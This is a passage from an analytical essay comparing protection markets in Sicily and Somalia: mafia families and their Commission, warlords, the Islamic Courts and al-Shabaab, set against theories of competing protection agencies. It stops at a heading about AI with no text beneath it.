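| Limited | 5 | 3 |
| Medium | 17 | 3 |
| Strong | 11 | 0 |

The average score was 0.71 points higher where owners had divided the land, with a standard error of 0.26. The difference was 0.70 after allowing for the province and 0.59 after also allowing for vineyards, which were worth more to thieves than grain. But land division accounts for only 6 percent of the variation in scores, and 22 of the 55 towns with divided land had no mafia. The result also fits Franchetti's older explanation, because guards may have lost their employers in the towns where estates broke up.

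Lemon growers also had reason to hire protection. Demand grew after the British navy began giving sailors lemon juice against scurvy in the 1790s, and by the mid-1880s New York alone received 2.5 million cases of Italian citrus fruit a year, mostly from Palermo. The mayor of Bisacquino estimated that 1,000 lemon plants cost 2,000 lire and made a profit of 14,000, while 1,000 vines cost 60 lire and made a profit of 50. Growers had to pay for irrigation and wait years for the first crop, and a thief could easily strip a grove in one night. After a grower and a broker made a deal, they put a lemon on top of the gate to show that the fruit was sold and under mafia protection.

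In the 1880s local judges in 143 Sicilian towns reported the most common crime, and those in 51 towns named the mafia. Judges were about 20 percentage points more likely to name it where citrus was a main crop, allowing for other crops and the size of estates. Wealth or good roads could have encouraged both lemon growing and the mafia. Because frost kills lemon trees, a second comparison uses how long each town stays free of frost, and it gives a larger effect of about 54 points. This comparison is also imperfect, since the mildest places are near the coast and its ports.

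The same reports suggest that the freed guards mattered more than competition among owners. Judges named the mafia more often in towns where reforms had broken up estates, but how divided the land ended up made no clear difference.

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Giuseppe De Feo and Giacomo De Luca studied a later source of demand. In 1893, during a severe drought, peasants in many towns formed leagues called Fasci to demand better terms, and landowners and estate managers turned to the mafia to resist them. The economists used rainfall to separate the leagues' effect from other differences between towns, and found that the leagues had helped to spread the mafia by 1900. These buyers of protection wanted it against their own labourers, who threatened the owners' profits but were not thieves.

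These explanations are compatible, since the land reforms came first, the lemon boom built up over the century, and the leagues arrived near the century's end. They all explain where people bought protection, but not how many protectors survived.

### A family for each territory

An official report of 1876 said the mafia had no statutes, meetings or leaders. According to Bandiera, most villages had a single group, called a cosca, and two or more groups shared the larger towns. The groups had little to do with each other except when they helped to recover stolen goods or fought over a border. Gambetta describes the early mafia as an erratic coalition of local monopolies. Franchetti thought only an equally strong and fierce coalition could stop another from expanding.

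In *Organizing Crime*, the economists Peter Leeson and Douglas Rogers describe the more formal families of the later twentieth century. A boss appoints a deputy and one or more captains, each of whom supervises a few ordinary members, known as men of honour. Most estimates put the number of families between about 100 and 186. Most families have 10 to 30 members. The largest, in Catania, had 214 members at its height, but only 44 of them were men of honour.

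Nobody may sell protection in a family's territory without the boss's permission. In the late 1970s or early 1980s, a group of men demanded money from a construction company in Messina that already had a protector, and one of them was killed. Damiano Caruso, a mafioso who stopped obeying orders, was killed on his boss's instructions, as were his mistress and her daughter, who was about fourteen.

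Sicily had a hundred or more Mafia families, but a shopkeeper in any one territory could not choose among them, much like the lorry drivers in El Salvador.

Families seem to have stayed small for good reasons. A protector has to know which businesses are making money, who is new in the neighbourhood and who might talk to the police, and he learns this from relatives and friends. Leeson and Rogers add that small families can watch their own members more easily. A boss who took over a distant town would have lost both advantages.

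### Why protectors accepted a boss

Leeson and Rogers also ask why men who could sell protection by themselves would obey a boss. They argue that low start-up costs favour hierarchy. This may seem odd, because in ordinary industries we expect big organisations where starting up is expensive. (A sentence in their introduction has the costs the wrong way round.)

When anyone can enter a business cheaply, competition pushes down earnings, so its members have much to gain from agreeing to limit their numbers. Criminals can enforce such an agreement by killing people who break it, which deters cheats better than a fine but cannot be undone. If every member could kill suspected cheats, a single mistake might start a war that killed most of the members. So they leave this power to one boss, who has a reason to shut out newcomers because he keeps the resulting profits. The boss may turn on the members,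 so hierarchy is worth the risk only where they have a lot of competition to suppress.

Someone entering the protection business in Sicily needed a gun, or sometimes only his fists. But Caribbean pirates in the early eighteenth century needed an armed ship, and their crews averaged 80 men. At most about 2,400 pirates were active at once, enough for only 30 crews of that size. Leeson and Rogers think pirates therefore had little reason to form a cartel.

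The comparison is ingenious, but it covers only two trades, and they differ in other ways. Pirates could sail away from each other, while mafiosi had to share a town. Start-up costs in protection may also be higher than they look. Gambetta stresses that clients pay for a reputation for violence, which a newcomer has to earn. Leeson and Rogers accept that this can matter but think the cost is small compared with what piracy required.

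Leeson and Rogers find more support in the heroin trade, which mafiosi entered on a large scale in the 1970s. Refining heroin required laboratories, foreign suppliers and skilled chemists. Mafiosi could choose partners from other families or from outside the mafia, often without asking their boss, and Leeson and Rogers think this loosened the hierarchy.

The timing does not fit this theory well, however. The families set up their first island-wide commission in 1975, and one faction gained more central control than ever before in the early 1980s, when heroin was very profitable. Leeson and Rogers partly answer this objection by pointing out that the 1975 commission regulated protection, not drugs. But in the 1990s the Sicilian families lost their leading place in drug trafficking and came to rely more on protection money. If the theory were right, their joint hierarchy should then have recovered,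 and it did not. Arrests may explain why, but in that case policing matters at least as much as start-up costs.

### The Commission

Bosses also made it easier for families to deal with each other. In a hypothetical province with 60 families, 1,770 agreements would be needed to cover every pair. If every three neighbouring families chose one boss to represent them, the 20 representatives would need only 190 agreements and could all meet in one room.

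Under the Sicilian Commission system, about three neighbouring families generally formed a district headed by one of their bosses, and the district heads sat on a commission for the province. Leeson and Rogers date the first provincial commissions to 1957, when most Sicilian provinces acquired one. A mafia war broke up the system in 1963, and the families revived it in 1969. The island-wide commission of 1975 added representatives from most provinces, but not from Messina, Syracuse or Ragusa.

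The main rules concerned killing and territory. Anyone who wanted to commit a murder needed permission from the boss of the place where it would happen, and the Commission was supposed to enforce this. A builder who wanted to work in another family's territory had to ask permission through his own family or protector. The island-wide commission decided whether he could work in another province. Antonio Calderone, a mafioso from Catania who later testified, said that almost every Sicilian business of a certain size sought mafia protection, partly to keep out firms from northern Italy.

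Families also helped builders and politicians divide up public contracts. *Shaping mafia power through extortion* describes the arrangement, which participants called the *tavolino* (little table). They shared out the work before the bidding, and the mafia received a fixed 3 percent of each contract.

These rules made the families a cartel, close to Cowen and Sutter's network of protectors that shuts out newcomers. But each family was already killing intruders in its own territory before the Commission existed, and the Commission mainly stopped families from intruding on each other.

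Leeson and Rogers write that agreements between Mafia families worked only intermittently and broke down when important families fell out. Much of what we know about the rules comes from a few men who testified, above all Tommaso Buscetta of Palermo. He had lost many relatives in a war between the families, and may have remembered the Commission before the war as more orderly than it was.

### The Corleone faction

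Historians usually date that war to 1981–83, though Leeson and Rogers put it between 1978 and 1981. A faction from Corleone, an inland town south of Palermo, won it with the help of allies inside the Palermo families and then ran the Commission. A former prosecutor quoted in *Shaping mafia power through extortion* says the faction's leader, Salvatore Riina, moved the real power from Palermo to Corleone.

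The winners did not merge the families into one firm. Families kept their territories, and research that Leeson and Rogers cite found they had no duty to share criminal income with each other. But a family that cannot refuse the Commission's orders is no longer an independent protector, even if it still collects its own money. For perhaps a decade, much of Sicily came close to having a single provider that worked through local branches.

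In Sicily, one faction took over the cartel's Commission, an outcome that neither Nozick nor Cowen quite predicted. Shopkeepers did not leave weak families for strong ones, so there was no spiral of the kind Nozick described. Cowen expected the members of a cartel to rule together. Taking over the Commission was probably easier than conquering a hundred territories, because it already claimed the right to decide who could kill whom. A shared court may therefore make a takeover easier, since a faction that controls the court does not have to replace everyone who answers to it.

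The victory also gave the losers a reason to go to the police. Buscetta decided to confess in 1983, after the murder of half his family, and his evidence helped bring nearly 500 people to trial in Palermo. After the courts upheld the verdicts, the mafia retaliated in 1992 by killing two of the judges who had prepared the case, Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino, with bombs. The state arrested thousands of mafiosi, and hundreds of them gave evidence. The police caught Riina in January 1993.

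### Failed attempts to rebuild

The Commission stopped working properly after Riina's arrest. Leeson and Rogers cite research that found no full meeting of the Palermo commission after 1994. Bernardo Provenzano, another leader from Corleone, made the important decisions with three other men, whom he seldom met. This gave the individual bosses more freedom. The police arrested Provenzano in 2006.

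Riina stayed in prison until he died in 2017, and the heads of the families tried to restore a central body only after his death. They met in 2018 at Baida, on the edge of Palermo, and the police arrested many of them that year. In July 2026 a court convicted bosses from two Palermo districts over the new Commission, and many other defendants' sentences were already final, as the journalist Riccardo Lo Verso reported in *Stangata per i boss di Pagliarelli e Porta Nuova* (2026).

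Without the Commission, families have found it harder to settle disputes. Two armed groups fought in daylight in Palermo's Zen neighbourhood in September 2020. A boss in the Partanna Mondello district refused to accept another's authority over extortion there, and talked of picking up his revolver again. Some cooperation survives, since the heads of two neighbouring districts met to talk over a different quarrel. Nigerian gangs have also established themselves in Palermo's Ballarò area, which the families would hardly have allowed in the 1980s.

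The districts have lasted. In July 2026, a Palermo court convicted 31 people from the Tommaso Natale–San Lorenzo district (Lo Verso, *I boss di San Lorenzo e i cani con la barba*, 2026). The same month, Italy's highest criminal court ruled on bosses, followers and drug traffickers from Villagrazia–Santa Maria di Gesù, who had even decided which singers performed at the neighbourhood festival (Lo Verso, *Boss e trafficanti*, 2026). More than 60 convictions followed in Porta Nuova in November, in one branch of an inquiry that had led to 181 arrests the year before (Lo Verso, *Mafia, stangata a Porta Nuova*, 2026).

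These cases show that the police can arrest members at every level of the organisation and that others keep replacing them. Convictions are an imperfect measure of the mafia's strength, though, because a district with few convictions may have either a weak family or a careful one.

The table gives the outcome that best fits each period.

| Period | Relations between families | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
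| Nineteenth century to 1957 | Occasional cooperation and border wars | Local monopolies |
| 1957–63 and 1969 to the late 1970s | Commissions regulate killing and territory | Cartel |
| Early 1980s to 1993 | One faction controls the Commission | Near-takeover |
| Since 1993 | No lasting Commission | Weakened local monopolies |

The first row is the least certain, since secret agreements before the 1950s may have left no trace. The dates also don't show differences between provinces, and the Corleone faction's hold was probably weaker far from Palermo.

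### Paying for protection today

Shopkeepers in Palermo still cannot choose which mafia family protects them, but they can increasingly turn to the state instead of the local family. *Shaping mafia power through extortion* traces this change using ten expert interviews and the records of six police operations from 2018 to 2025. These sources show clearly how extortion works, but most come from cases the police discovered, so they may make the families look weaker or clumsier than they are.

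In the 1970s and 1980s, Mafia families demanded large sums from selected businesses, especially builders. After the arrests of the 1990s, they asked almost everyone for small sums. Shopkeepers were less likely to go to the police over a small payment, and collecting from so many people showed the whole neighbourhood who was in charge.

This became harder after 2004, when a movement called Addiopizzo ("goodbye, protection money") began to organise businesses that refused to pay and consumers who promised to shop at them. Refusing alone had been very dangerous. Libero Grassi, a Palermo businessman, publicly refused to pay in January 1991, and the mafia murdered him that August. When hundreds of businesses refused together and reported any threats, each was much safer. A former extortionist testified that his group left members of the movement alone because the investigations caused more trouble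 than the money was worth.

In Bandiera's example, the mafia's profit depends on each owner's fear of being the only one without protection. Addiopizzo reduced this fear by bringing together shopkeepers who refused to pay. Like the merchants who organised boycotts, the shopkeepers gained power over their protector by acting together. But the merchants could threaten to take their trade elsewhere, while the shopkeepers relied on the police.

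Mafia families have lost much of their hold in well-off areas such as Libertà and Viale Lazio, where Addiopizzo has many supporters. They still collect protection money widely in Zen, Brancaccio and other poor neighbourhoods, where they also support prisoners' relatives and find people work. Some families have become more selective again about whom they charge. A boss in Villabate wanted to concentrate on the bigger bars and restaurants, because a payment of 1,700 euros could support his family and one of 500 could not.

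Many mafia families now make a business use a particular supplier or security service, or hire someone the family chooses, instead of asking for cash. The owner would have had some of these costs anyway, so he has less reason to report the demand. Other owners, particularly in construction, themselves ask the mafia to collect debts, recover stolen goods or get rid of a competitor. Palermo's chief prosecutor says that people now pay out of convenience as well as fear. By the test used earlier, part of such a payment is for a real service, but some of that service involves harming other people.

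Some violence continues. In June 2026 anti-mafia prosecutors ordered the detention of eight people in and around western Palermo on suspicion of extortion, arson and shootings, according to Sicilianews24's *Blitz contro l'ondata criminale a Palermo* (2026).

### Protectors under a hostile state

Someone who expects competing agencies to work well could object that Sicily is weak evidence about them, because the mafia operated under a state that was trying to imprison its members. A family that absorbed its neighbours would have needed hundreds of members, any of whom might have talked to the police, and if it had openly formed an army, the state would have sent soldiers. The law may therefore have kept the families small. It also created some of their business, since smugglers and bid-riggers cannot take their disputes to court.

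The objection is strongest for the years after 1980. The state removed the only faction that came close to ruling all the others, partly because that faction's defeated rivals could turn to the state. Without police to confess to, Buscetta would have had to submit, hide or fight on, and the Corleone faction might have kept its power. So the return to local monopolies after 1993 is poor evidence that such markets resist consolidation.

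Law enforcement is a weaker explanation for why families did not merge in the nineteenth century, when police hardly reached the countryside. Parliament was still arguing in 1875 over whether Sicily needed emergency measures. A strong family had little to fear from the police if it took over the next village, yet observers described one group per village and wars over the borders. The state was not always hostile later on, either. Gambetta argues that democratic politicians were tempted to come to terms with mafiosi who controlled votes, and that the Fascist regime, which did not need those votes, did more to suppress the mafiosi. Local monopolies therefore seem to have been fairly stable even when law enforcement did not restrain the families.

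A hostile state may make the evidence for Cowen's argument stronger. Arrests and informers ought to make secret agreements harder to keep, but the families still agreed on territories and kept newcomers out for long periods. On the other hand, open warfare attracts the police, which gives criminals a reason to cooperate that lawful agencies would not have. We cannot tell which effect was larger.

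Clients in Sicily were never free to change protectors, so the mafia was not the kind of market Friedman had in mind, as his defenders could point out. But the families themselves denied clients this freedom by driving out or killing anyone who offered an alternative, and they began doing so when the state was at its weakest.

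## Somalia: whether one protector could overcome the clan militias

Protectors in Sicily always had to deal with a state, even when it was weak, whereas in Somalia the state disappeared. In January 1991, clan-based movements overthrew General Siad Barre, who had ruled since 1969, and then fought over who would replace him. War and drought killed about 300,000 people within a year. For the next fifteen years, people in southern Somalia relied on a mixture of relatives, militias, hired guards and religious courts. In 2006 the courts drove the militia leaders out of the capital, Mogadishu, and soon held most of the south. Ethiopia invaded at the end of that year.

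### Relatives who share the cost

The oldest form of protection was xeer, Somali customary law, which predates colonial rule. *Somalia after state collapse* (Powell, Ford and Nowrasteh, 2008) describes how it works. Every Somali is born into a group of relatives who share a great-grandfather, and the group acts as an insurer. If a member kills, injures or robs someone, he owes compensation, and his relatives must pay if he can't or won't. The usual payment is 100 camels for killing a man and 50 for killing a woman. Someone who steals an animal normally has to return two.

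Elders who know the law well hear cases. When the two sides belong to different clans, elders from both try to agree, and if they fail, they appoint an elder from a third clan. If the offender resists, the elders can call on the clan's men to enforce the verdict.

Few people could pay 100 camels alone. If 200 relatives share the debt, each owes half a camel, which is affordable but still gives them a reason to restrain a violent cousin. A family that is tired of paying can publicly disown him. He must then find another group to sponsor him or leave the clan.

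In principle, Somalis had more choice than Icelandic farmers. An adult could join any insurance group that would accept him or start a new one, whereas Icelandic law limited the number of chieftaincies. Powell and colleagues quote the anthropologist Catherine Besteman, who wrote that changing clans was "quick and easy" in the south. Clans did not have neat territories, so people could often change protectors without moving. This is close to the market Friedman described.

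But the value of a claim depended on the strength of the group backing it. Many farmers along the southern rivers were Bantu, whom other Somalis often regarded as inferior. Much of the fighting took place on these farmers' land, and rival faction leaders seized their property.

### Paying at every checkpoint

The faction leaders, usually called warlords, each ruled a territory with a militia drawn mainly from one clan. In *The Security Bazaar* (2015), the political scientist Aisha Ahmad draws on interviews with more than forty of the country's most powerful business owners, who had to pay the warlords to move goods.

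Lorries leaving Mogadishu had to stop at one militia checkpoint after another, so the fifteen-minute drive to the town of Afgooye took five or six hours. A mid-sized trader said that checkpoints on that road added $4 or $5 to the price of a sack of sugar. The Coca-Cola plant in Mogadishu produced about 15,000 cases a month, a small fraction of its capacity, because its manager could not sell outside the city.

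One of Mogadishu's biggest traders recalled that a checkpoint charging 1,000 shillings would charge 100,000 two years later, which he blamed on inflation and greed. If he remembered correctly, greed explains most of the increase, since *Better off stateless* (Leeson 2007) reports that the Somali shilling lost only about 6 percent of its value against the dollar in an average year between 1991 and 2000.

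Traders could hire their own guards, but this was expensive too. The company that ran the port of El Ma'an needed 1,000 soldiers and 100 pickup trucks with mounted guns, and its chief executive said 80 percent of its revenue went on security.

### Why no warlord won

Ahmad explains the stalemate mainly by clan loyalty. A warlord sold protection to his own clan against the others, which limited the number of clients who could pay for his army. Those clients could not easily switch to a warlord from another clan. This seems to conflict with Besteman's account of how easily people changed clans. Both could be right, since a farmer joining a neighbouring clan for grazing land is a much smaller matter than a rich trader changing sides in a war.

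New factions also kept forming, and the number of checkpoints rose with the number of factions in the mid-1990s. A few gunmen could set up a checkpoint on a stretch of road, so a warlord who beat one rival soon faced others, like the competing lords in Konrad and Skaperdas's model.

The factions had several sources of income, so it was hard to defeat any of them by cutting off its funds. *Somalia's evolving political market place* describes them as a "competitive oligopoly" of armed groups that lived on looting, extortion, seized land and the manipulation of aid. Some warlords also had foreign backers.

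Barre had used the state to give land and water to his own clan and its allies. Leeson argues that each faction expected any new ruler to do the same or worse, and so resisted whoever seemed likely to take power. When the United Nations sent troops in 1992, violence surged, partly because factions thought the troops would upset the balance between them. Powell and colleagues suggest that the fighting died down after the UN left in 1995 because a new government to capture had become less likely.

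Peace conferences did not overcome the clan militias. In 2000 clan leaders meeting in Djibouti set up a Transitional National Government without the warlords, who ignored it. Talks in Kenya in 2004 produced a Transitional Federal Government and gave seats in its parliament to nearly every warlord who could have wrecked it. The seats made an agreement possible, but they also gave ambitious men a reason to keep a militia.

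### Living standards without a government

Leeson compared Somalia in the last five years of Barre's rule with Somalia in 2000–2005. Of 18 indicators, 14 improved, two got worse and one stayed the same. He treated the change in the remaining one, income per person, as uncertain. The table gives nine of the 18.

| | 1985–1990 | 2000–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 46.0 | 48.5 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 152 | 115 |
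| Deaths of mothers per 100,000 births | 1,600 | 1,100 |
| People living on less than $1 a day | 60% | 43% |
| People with access to a health facility | 28% | 55% |
| Telephones per 1,000 people | 1.9 | 14.9 |
| Adult literacy | 24% | 19% |
| School enrolment | 12.9% | 7.5% |
| Income per person | $836 | $600 |

Leeson thinks the earlier income figure is too high. Factory managers under Barre exaggerated their output, much of that output was military equipment, and foreign aid equalled 58 percent of national income in the mid-1980s, compared with 9 percent later. Aid had also paid for nearly all education, which may explain why fewer children went to school afterwards.

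The data are very poor. One of the 14 improvements is a fall in the share of babies with a low birth weight from 16 percent to 0.3 percent, which is almost certainly an error because it is far lower than in any rich country. Leeson reports that infant mortality fell by 24 percent, but Powell and colleagues used World Bank figures that show no change between 1990 and 2005. Their figures for life expectancy in 1990 also differ by about four years.

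Leeson's choice of years favours statelessness. The earlier period covers the end of a brutal dictatorship, including a civil war in the north that began in 1988. The later one begins nearly a decade after the state collapsed, so it omits the deaths of 1991–92, and it ends before the fighting of 2006. Leeson points out both limits. A full account of life without a government would have to include the war that followed the collapse, even if Barre's policy of setting clans against each other helped cause it.

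Powell and colleagues compared Somalia with 41 other countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Between 1990 and 2005, Somalia rose from 37th to 17th for its death rate, from 37th to 18th for life expectancy and from 29th to 8th for telephone lines. It fell from 32nd to 38th for infant mortality and stayed near the bottom for immunisation. They also compared it with five African countries that had fought wars at about the same time, and Somalia improved more than the average of the five on five of seven measures. This is the most useful comparison because any country is likely to improve when a war ends. However, five very different countries are a small sample.

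Somalis abroad also sent home between $500 million and $1 billion a year. Powell and colleagues doubt that this money explains the improvement, because Nigeria, Senegal, Sudan and Uganda received similar or larger sums and on average improved less on most measures. But they compare totals rather than amounts per person, and Nigeria has more than ten times as many people as Somalia. Leeson argues that the state's collapse helped the money flow, since Barre had outlawed an earlier system for sending it. That is fair, but the war had also driven many of the senders abroad.

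The national averages include the north, where Somaliland and Puntland had set up their own administrations. In Somaliland 45 percent of people had access to water, compared with 29 percent in Somalia as a whole, although more mothers died in childbirth in Somaliland. Some of the progress may therefore have come from places that had something like a government.

The livestock trade provides more direct evidence about protection. Brokers on the Kenyan border guarantee that the animals they handle are not stolen, and they are liable if they are wrong. If theft had increased, they would probably have raised their fees, but the fees were the same in 1998 as in 1988. Fees were also lower on the Somali side of the border than on the Kenyan side. Yearly cattle sales at Garissa, a Kenyan market that Somali herders supply, grew from under 25,000 in 1989 to more than 100,000 in 1998. In a survey of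 84 traders that year, only 13 percent thought security was a bigger problem than in 1990.

Herders were probably no less safe after the state fell, because they had always depended on their relatives more than on Barre's police. Traders in Mogadishu, who depended on the warlords, fared much worse.

### Why traders paid the courts

Some Mogadishu traders began funding Islamic courts as early as 1994. The courts applied both sharia (Islamic law) and customary law. Each had authority over one branch of a clan, usually the Hawiye, the city's dominant clan. In 1999 leading businesspeople refused to pay the warlords of their own clans. They bought out the warlords' gunmen and put them under the courts' command.

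But separate courts could not keep order in the city, because a robber could attack a shipment in one neighbourhood and run home to another, where his clan shielded him. From 2004 Sheikh Sharif, who headed one of the courts, worked to merge all twelve into the Islamic Courts Union. One trader told Ahmad that businesspeople gave $1,000 a month for each district at the beginning of 2004 and $10,000 by the second half of 2005. Business leaders estimated that 70 to 75 percent of the city's businesspeople were contributing by 2006.

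Ahmad argues that the courts could charge less than the warlords because they could sell protection to every clan. Nearly all Somalis are Sunni Muslims, so a court could claim authority where a militia from another clan would have looked like an invader. With more clients, a court could take a smaller profit from each.

One protector can also be cheaper than several because it bears the whole loss when its toll drives traffic away. Suppose that 100 lorries a day would use a road if it were free, and that each coin added to the total toll keeps one lorry at home. A militia that controls the whole road earns most by charging 50 coins. If several militias each control a stretch, each has a reason to raise its own toll, because the others bear most of the loss from reduced traffic. With n militias, each does best to charge 100/(n + 1) coins when the others do the same.

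| Militias on the road | Toll charged by each | Total toll per lorry | Lorries a day | Total collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 9 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 900 |

Together, nine militias charge each lorry almost twice as much as one militia would, yet they collect much less in total. Replacing them with a single protector helps the traders and leaves more money for the protector.

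A Somali lorry had to pay every militia on its route, so each new militia raised the cost of the journey. In El Salvador, by contrast, drivers paid one gang at a time, and payments rose after the gangs made peace.

The warlords could have agreed to share a single lower toll, but each would have been tempted to charge a little extra, and a newcomer could have added another checkpoint. The courts avoided this problem by removing the other collectors.

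### What the traders remembered

In 2009 Ahmad surveyed 1,003 Mogadishu businesspeople staying in Nairobi. She asked them to rate on a five-point scale what they had paid for security under the warlords and under the courts, and to say when their businesses had done best. Traders were 33 percent more likely to choose the period of the courts over that of the Transitional National Government for each extra point they remembered paying the warlords, and 51 percent less likely for each extra point they remembered paying the courts. Support for Islamic law made no clear difference, and people who thought good Muslims made more trustworthy partners were less likely to prefer the courts.

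These results fit Ahmad's explanation, but only 20 percent of the traders said they had done best under the courts. More than half, 54 percent, chose the years of the Transitional National Government, which hardly governed. Ahmad notes that it took office during a worldwide boom, before the crackdown on Somali money transfers that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, so the answers may partly reflect business conditions at the time. The courts had also fallen more than two years earlier, and traders who missed the courts may have remembered their charges as lower than they were.

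In interviews, businesspeople from every Hawiye branch in the city told Ahmad that security had cost less under the courts. The chairman of one market said that for every $100 the warlords had forced traders to pay, the traders could give the courts $35 to remove the warlords. But that payment was for removing the warlords, and afterwards the courts could charge whatever they liked.

### Six months of one protector

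As the traders stopped paying, the warlords could no longer pay their soldiers. Many of these soldiers joined the courts' new armed wing, al-Shabaab ("the youth"). By June 2006 the courts had driven every warlord out of Mogadishu. Within six months, Ahmad writes, they held 90 percent of the Somali countryside. That figure seems too high if it includes the north, but they did control most of the south.

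Of these markets, Somalia's came closest to Nozick's declining spiral. Clients moved their money from the warlords to the courts, the warlords became weaker, and their remaining fighters left. The spiral started with high prices, which Friedman expected to drive clients away, rather than with a series of lost battles, as in Nozick's story. The courts undercut the warlords, much as Friedman's newcomer Murbard would have done, but then became a monopoly, which Friedman thought unlikely.

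Somalia also fits Cowen's argument about courts. The twelve courts merged so that criminals could not escape from one clan's area to another, and any peaceful system of protectors needs this sort of cooperation. The merger also gave the courts a joint army, which they used to remove everyone else who sold protection in the city.

The traders soon found that they had lost their bargaining power. The courts replaced voluntary contributions with taxes and stopped the trade in cigarettes and in qaat, a leaf that many Somalis chew as a stimulant. The owner of a large cigarette business, who had been one of the courts' main funders, told Ahmad that traders could not withdraw their support because the courts were now too powerful.

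Clan divisions also remained. Eleven of the twelve courts that merged belonged to the Hawiye, and one branch of that clan supplied most of the leaders. The union had overcome divisions within one large clan more thoroughly than divisions between clans. It might have met more resistance as it tried to govern people from other clans, but it did not last long enough to test this.

In December 2006 Ethiopia invaded with American support, defeated the courts within weeks, and installed the Transitional Federal Government, which included warlords, in Mogadishu. Leeson, like Powell and colleagues, blames the new violence largely on attempts to impose a government. That describes the invasion well, but the courts had also been building a government that year, mostly with local money, and many businesspeople had welcomed it.

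### Al-Shabaab as a tax collector

The invasion destroyed the courts' leadership but not their fighters. Al-Shabaab's commanders took up the cause of international jihad and recruited foreigners. They denounced Sheikh Sharif as a traitor when he made a deal with the transitional government in 2009. By 2010 al-Shabaab controlled most of the countryside. It collected tens of millions of dollars from the port of Kismayo and extorted large sums from businesses on the Afgooye road, where the warlords had once kept checkpoints. It formally joined al-Qaeda in 2012.

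Foreign governments paid for a larger African Union force and a new Federal Government, which recovered Mogadishu and other cities. Al-Shabaab lost Kismayo but kept collecting taxes. African Arguments' *A seat at the UN Security Council a state on the brink* (2025) describes al-Shabaab's tax system as efficient and says that the group and rival government bodies contest the vast majority of the country's territory. Some of what people pay probably buys real protection from bandits and other militias. But they also have good reason to fear al-Shabaab itself, so by the test used earlier, much of the money must be extortion.

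In late 2026 al-Shabaab still holds large parts of Somalia despite the presence of about 12,000 African Union troops, according to a BBC report in WardheerNews, *As foreign troops withdraw from Somalia, could al-Shabab take over?* (2026). Uganda, the largest contributor, began to withdraw in October, and Ethiopia reportedly plans to withdraw almost half of its troops. The African Union force could lose a third to half of its personnel, according to an AFP report in New Vision, *Fear and hope in Somalia as key army backer Uganda pulls out* (2026).

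Observers disagree about whether al-Shabaab will take over. Abdisalam Guleid, a former deputy director of Somalia's security agency, told the BBC that the most likely result was a takeover of Mogadishu like the Taliban's capture of Kabul in 2021. Omar Mahmood of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, told AFP that al-Shabaab was concentrating on the rest of the country and would leave the capital "for last". President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, whose term has ended, says the group cannot take control of Somalia (Garowe Online, *Al-Shabaab Cannot Take Control of Somalia, Says President*, 2026).

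The government's side has no single protector, because Somalia's regional states have their own forces and clan militias support rival politicians in a bitter dispute that threatens plans for direct elections. In early December 2026, federal and regional troops attacked al-Shabaab in the city of Baidoa. The government said al-Shabaab had joined forces there with groups led by a former regional president, Abdiaziz Laftagareen, according to allAfrica's *Somalia Launches Joint Offensive Against Al-Shabaab and Laftagareen-Aligned Fighters in Baidoa* (2026). The claim needs better evidence, since governments often accuse their opponents of working with terrorists, but if it is true, a politician still had armed support after losing office.

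Somalia is now closest to a set of local monopolies with violently disputed borders. But in some places al-Shabaab and officials may both demand payment, so a trader can have two protectors without being able to choose between them.

### Somaliland's negotiated administration

In the north-west, clan leaders declared independence as Somaliland in 1991. In 1993 elders from its clans spent several months at a conference in the town of Borama, where they agreed on a common government and chose a civilian president. They also gave elders a permanent role in government as the upper house of parliament. Fighting broke out again in 1994, and another conference ended it in 1997.

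The clans had agreed to share an army and an administration but kept their own law, and the new government did not replace the protection they provided. In 2005 it raised only $24.7 million in taxes and spent about 36 percent of its budget on security. Most people still took their disputes to elders under xeer. Powell and colleagues concluded that Somaliland hardly counted as a state, and they cite a report that a clan council actually ruled the area around Borama.

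Several things probably made agreement easier in the north than in the south. The main rebel movement had drawn most of its members from one clan, the Isaaq, so there were fewer armed rivals of equal strength. Powell and colleagues report that the northern clans had long resisted central control, while years of government money and favours had left the southern clans more open to manipulation. Nobody in the north could hope to capture Mogadishu's port, its aid or its claim to govern Somalia.

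Somaliland has held competitive elections and run its own security forces for decades, according to *Somaliland* (2026), from the sympathetic local outlet Saxafi Media. Israel recognised it on December 26, 2025 (Somaliland Sun, *Israel Presents Credentials to Somaliland and Begins Building Its New Embassy*, 2026). But SSC-Khatumo, an eastern region within its claimed borders, rejects its rule and sides with Somalia. The region's president has called Somaliland a "one-clan enclave" in an article on WardheerNews.

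Somaliland therefore shows that protectors can consolidate by agreement, without one conquering the others. It is weaker evidence that the south could have done the same, because the southern factions were much more evenly matched.

### Foreign troops and foreign money

Foreign power ended competition among protectors in Iceland, when Norway's king brought the last lords under his rule, but in Somalia it has mostly preserved it. The market had produced a single protector in the south by late 2006, but Ethiopia's army destroyed it. Since then, African Union soldiers have kept the Federal Government in power in Mogadishu, and without them al-Shabaab might have won years ago.

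Foreign money has also helped rival protectors survive. The United States pays about a quarter of the roughly $500 million annual budget of the UN office that supports Somali and African Union forces. *Hassan Sheikh Accuses UAE of Undermining Somalia's Unity, Targets Somaliland Ties* (Saxafi Media, 2026) reports that Mohamud accuses the United Arab Emirates of backing security forces outside federal control through deals over the ports of Berbera, Bosaso and Kismayo. *Somalia's Politics* reports that foreign money probably influenced the choice of president in two successive elections. The international relations scholar Claire Elder adds that foreign interventions have strengthened big logistics companies, which then destabilise the government.

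A protector with a foreign backer can survive even if its clients would rather pay someone else. In 2006, traders brought down the warlords by withholding their money, but this would not have worked against a government funded by aid or a militia supplied by a foreign state. Traders still care about the price, though. When Ahmad asked members of Mogadishu's new chamber of commerce in 2013 whether they would pay taxes to the Federal Government, they said it depended on the cost.

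The years before 2006 are therefore better evidence about the market, though even then the warlords had aid to steal and some had foreign sponsors. Many militias survived for fifteen years while serving their clients badly, then lost within months to a cheaper rival, the courts. Nobody knows whether the courts would have kept their monopoly. They had angered some of the businesspeople who had funded them, but those businesspeople no longer had another protector to pay.

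As foreign troops withdraw, it may become clearer what the Somali protectors would do by themselves. Shafici Mohamed, who wants all foreign troops to go, told AFP that the war would then end "with one side prevailing and taking control". Other countries would still have shaped that contest. Turkey has invested heavily in Somalia's army and has sometimes sent fighter jets to support it, while al-Shabaab has recruited and learned during twenty years of war against foreign armies.

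## How far the evidence carries over to artificial intelligence

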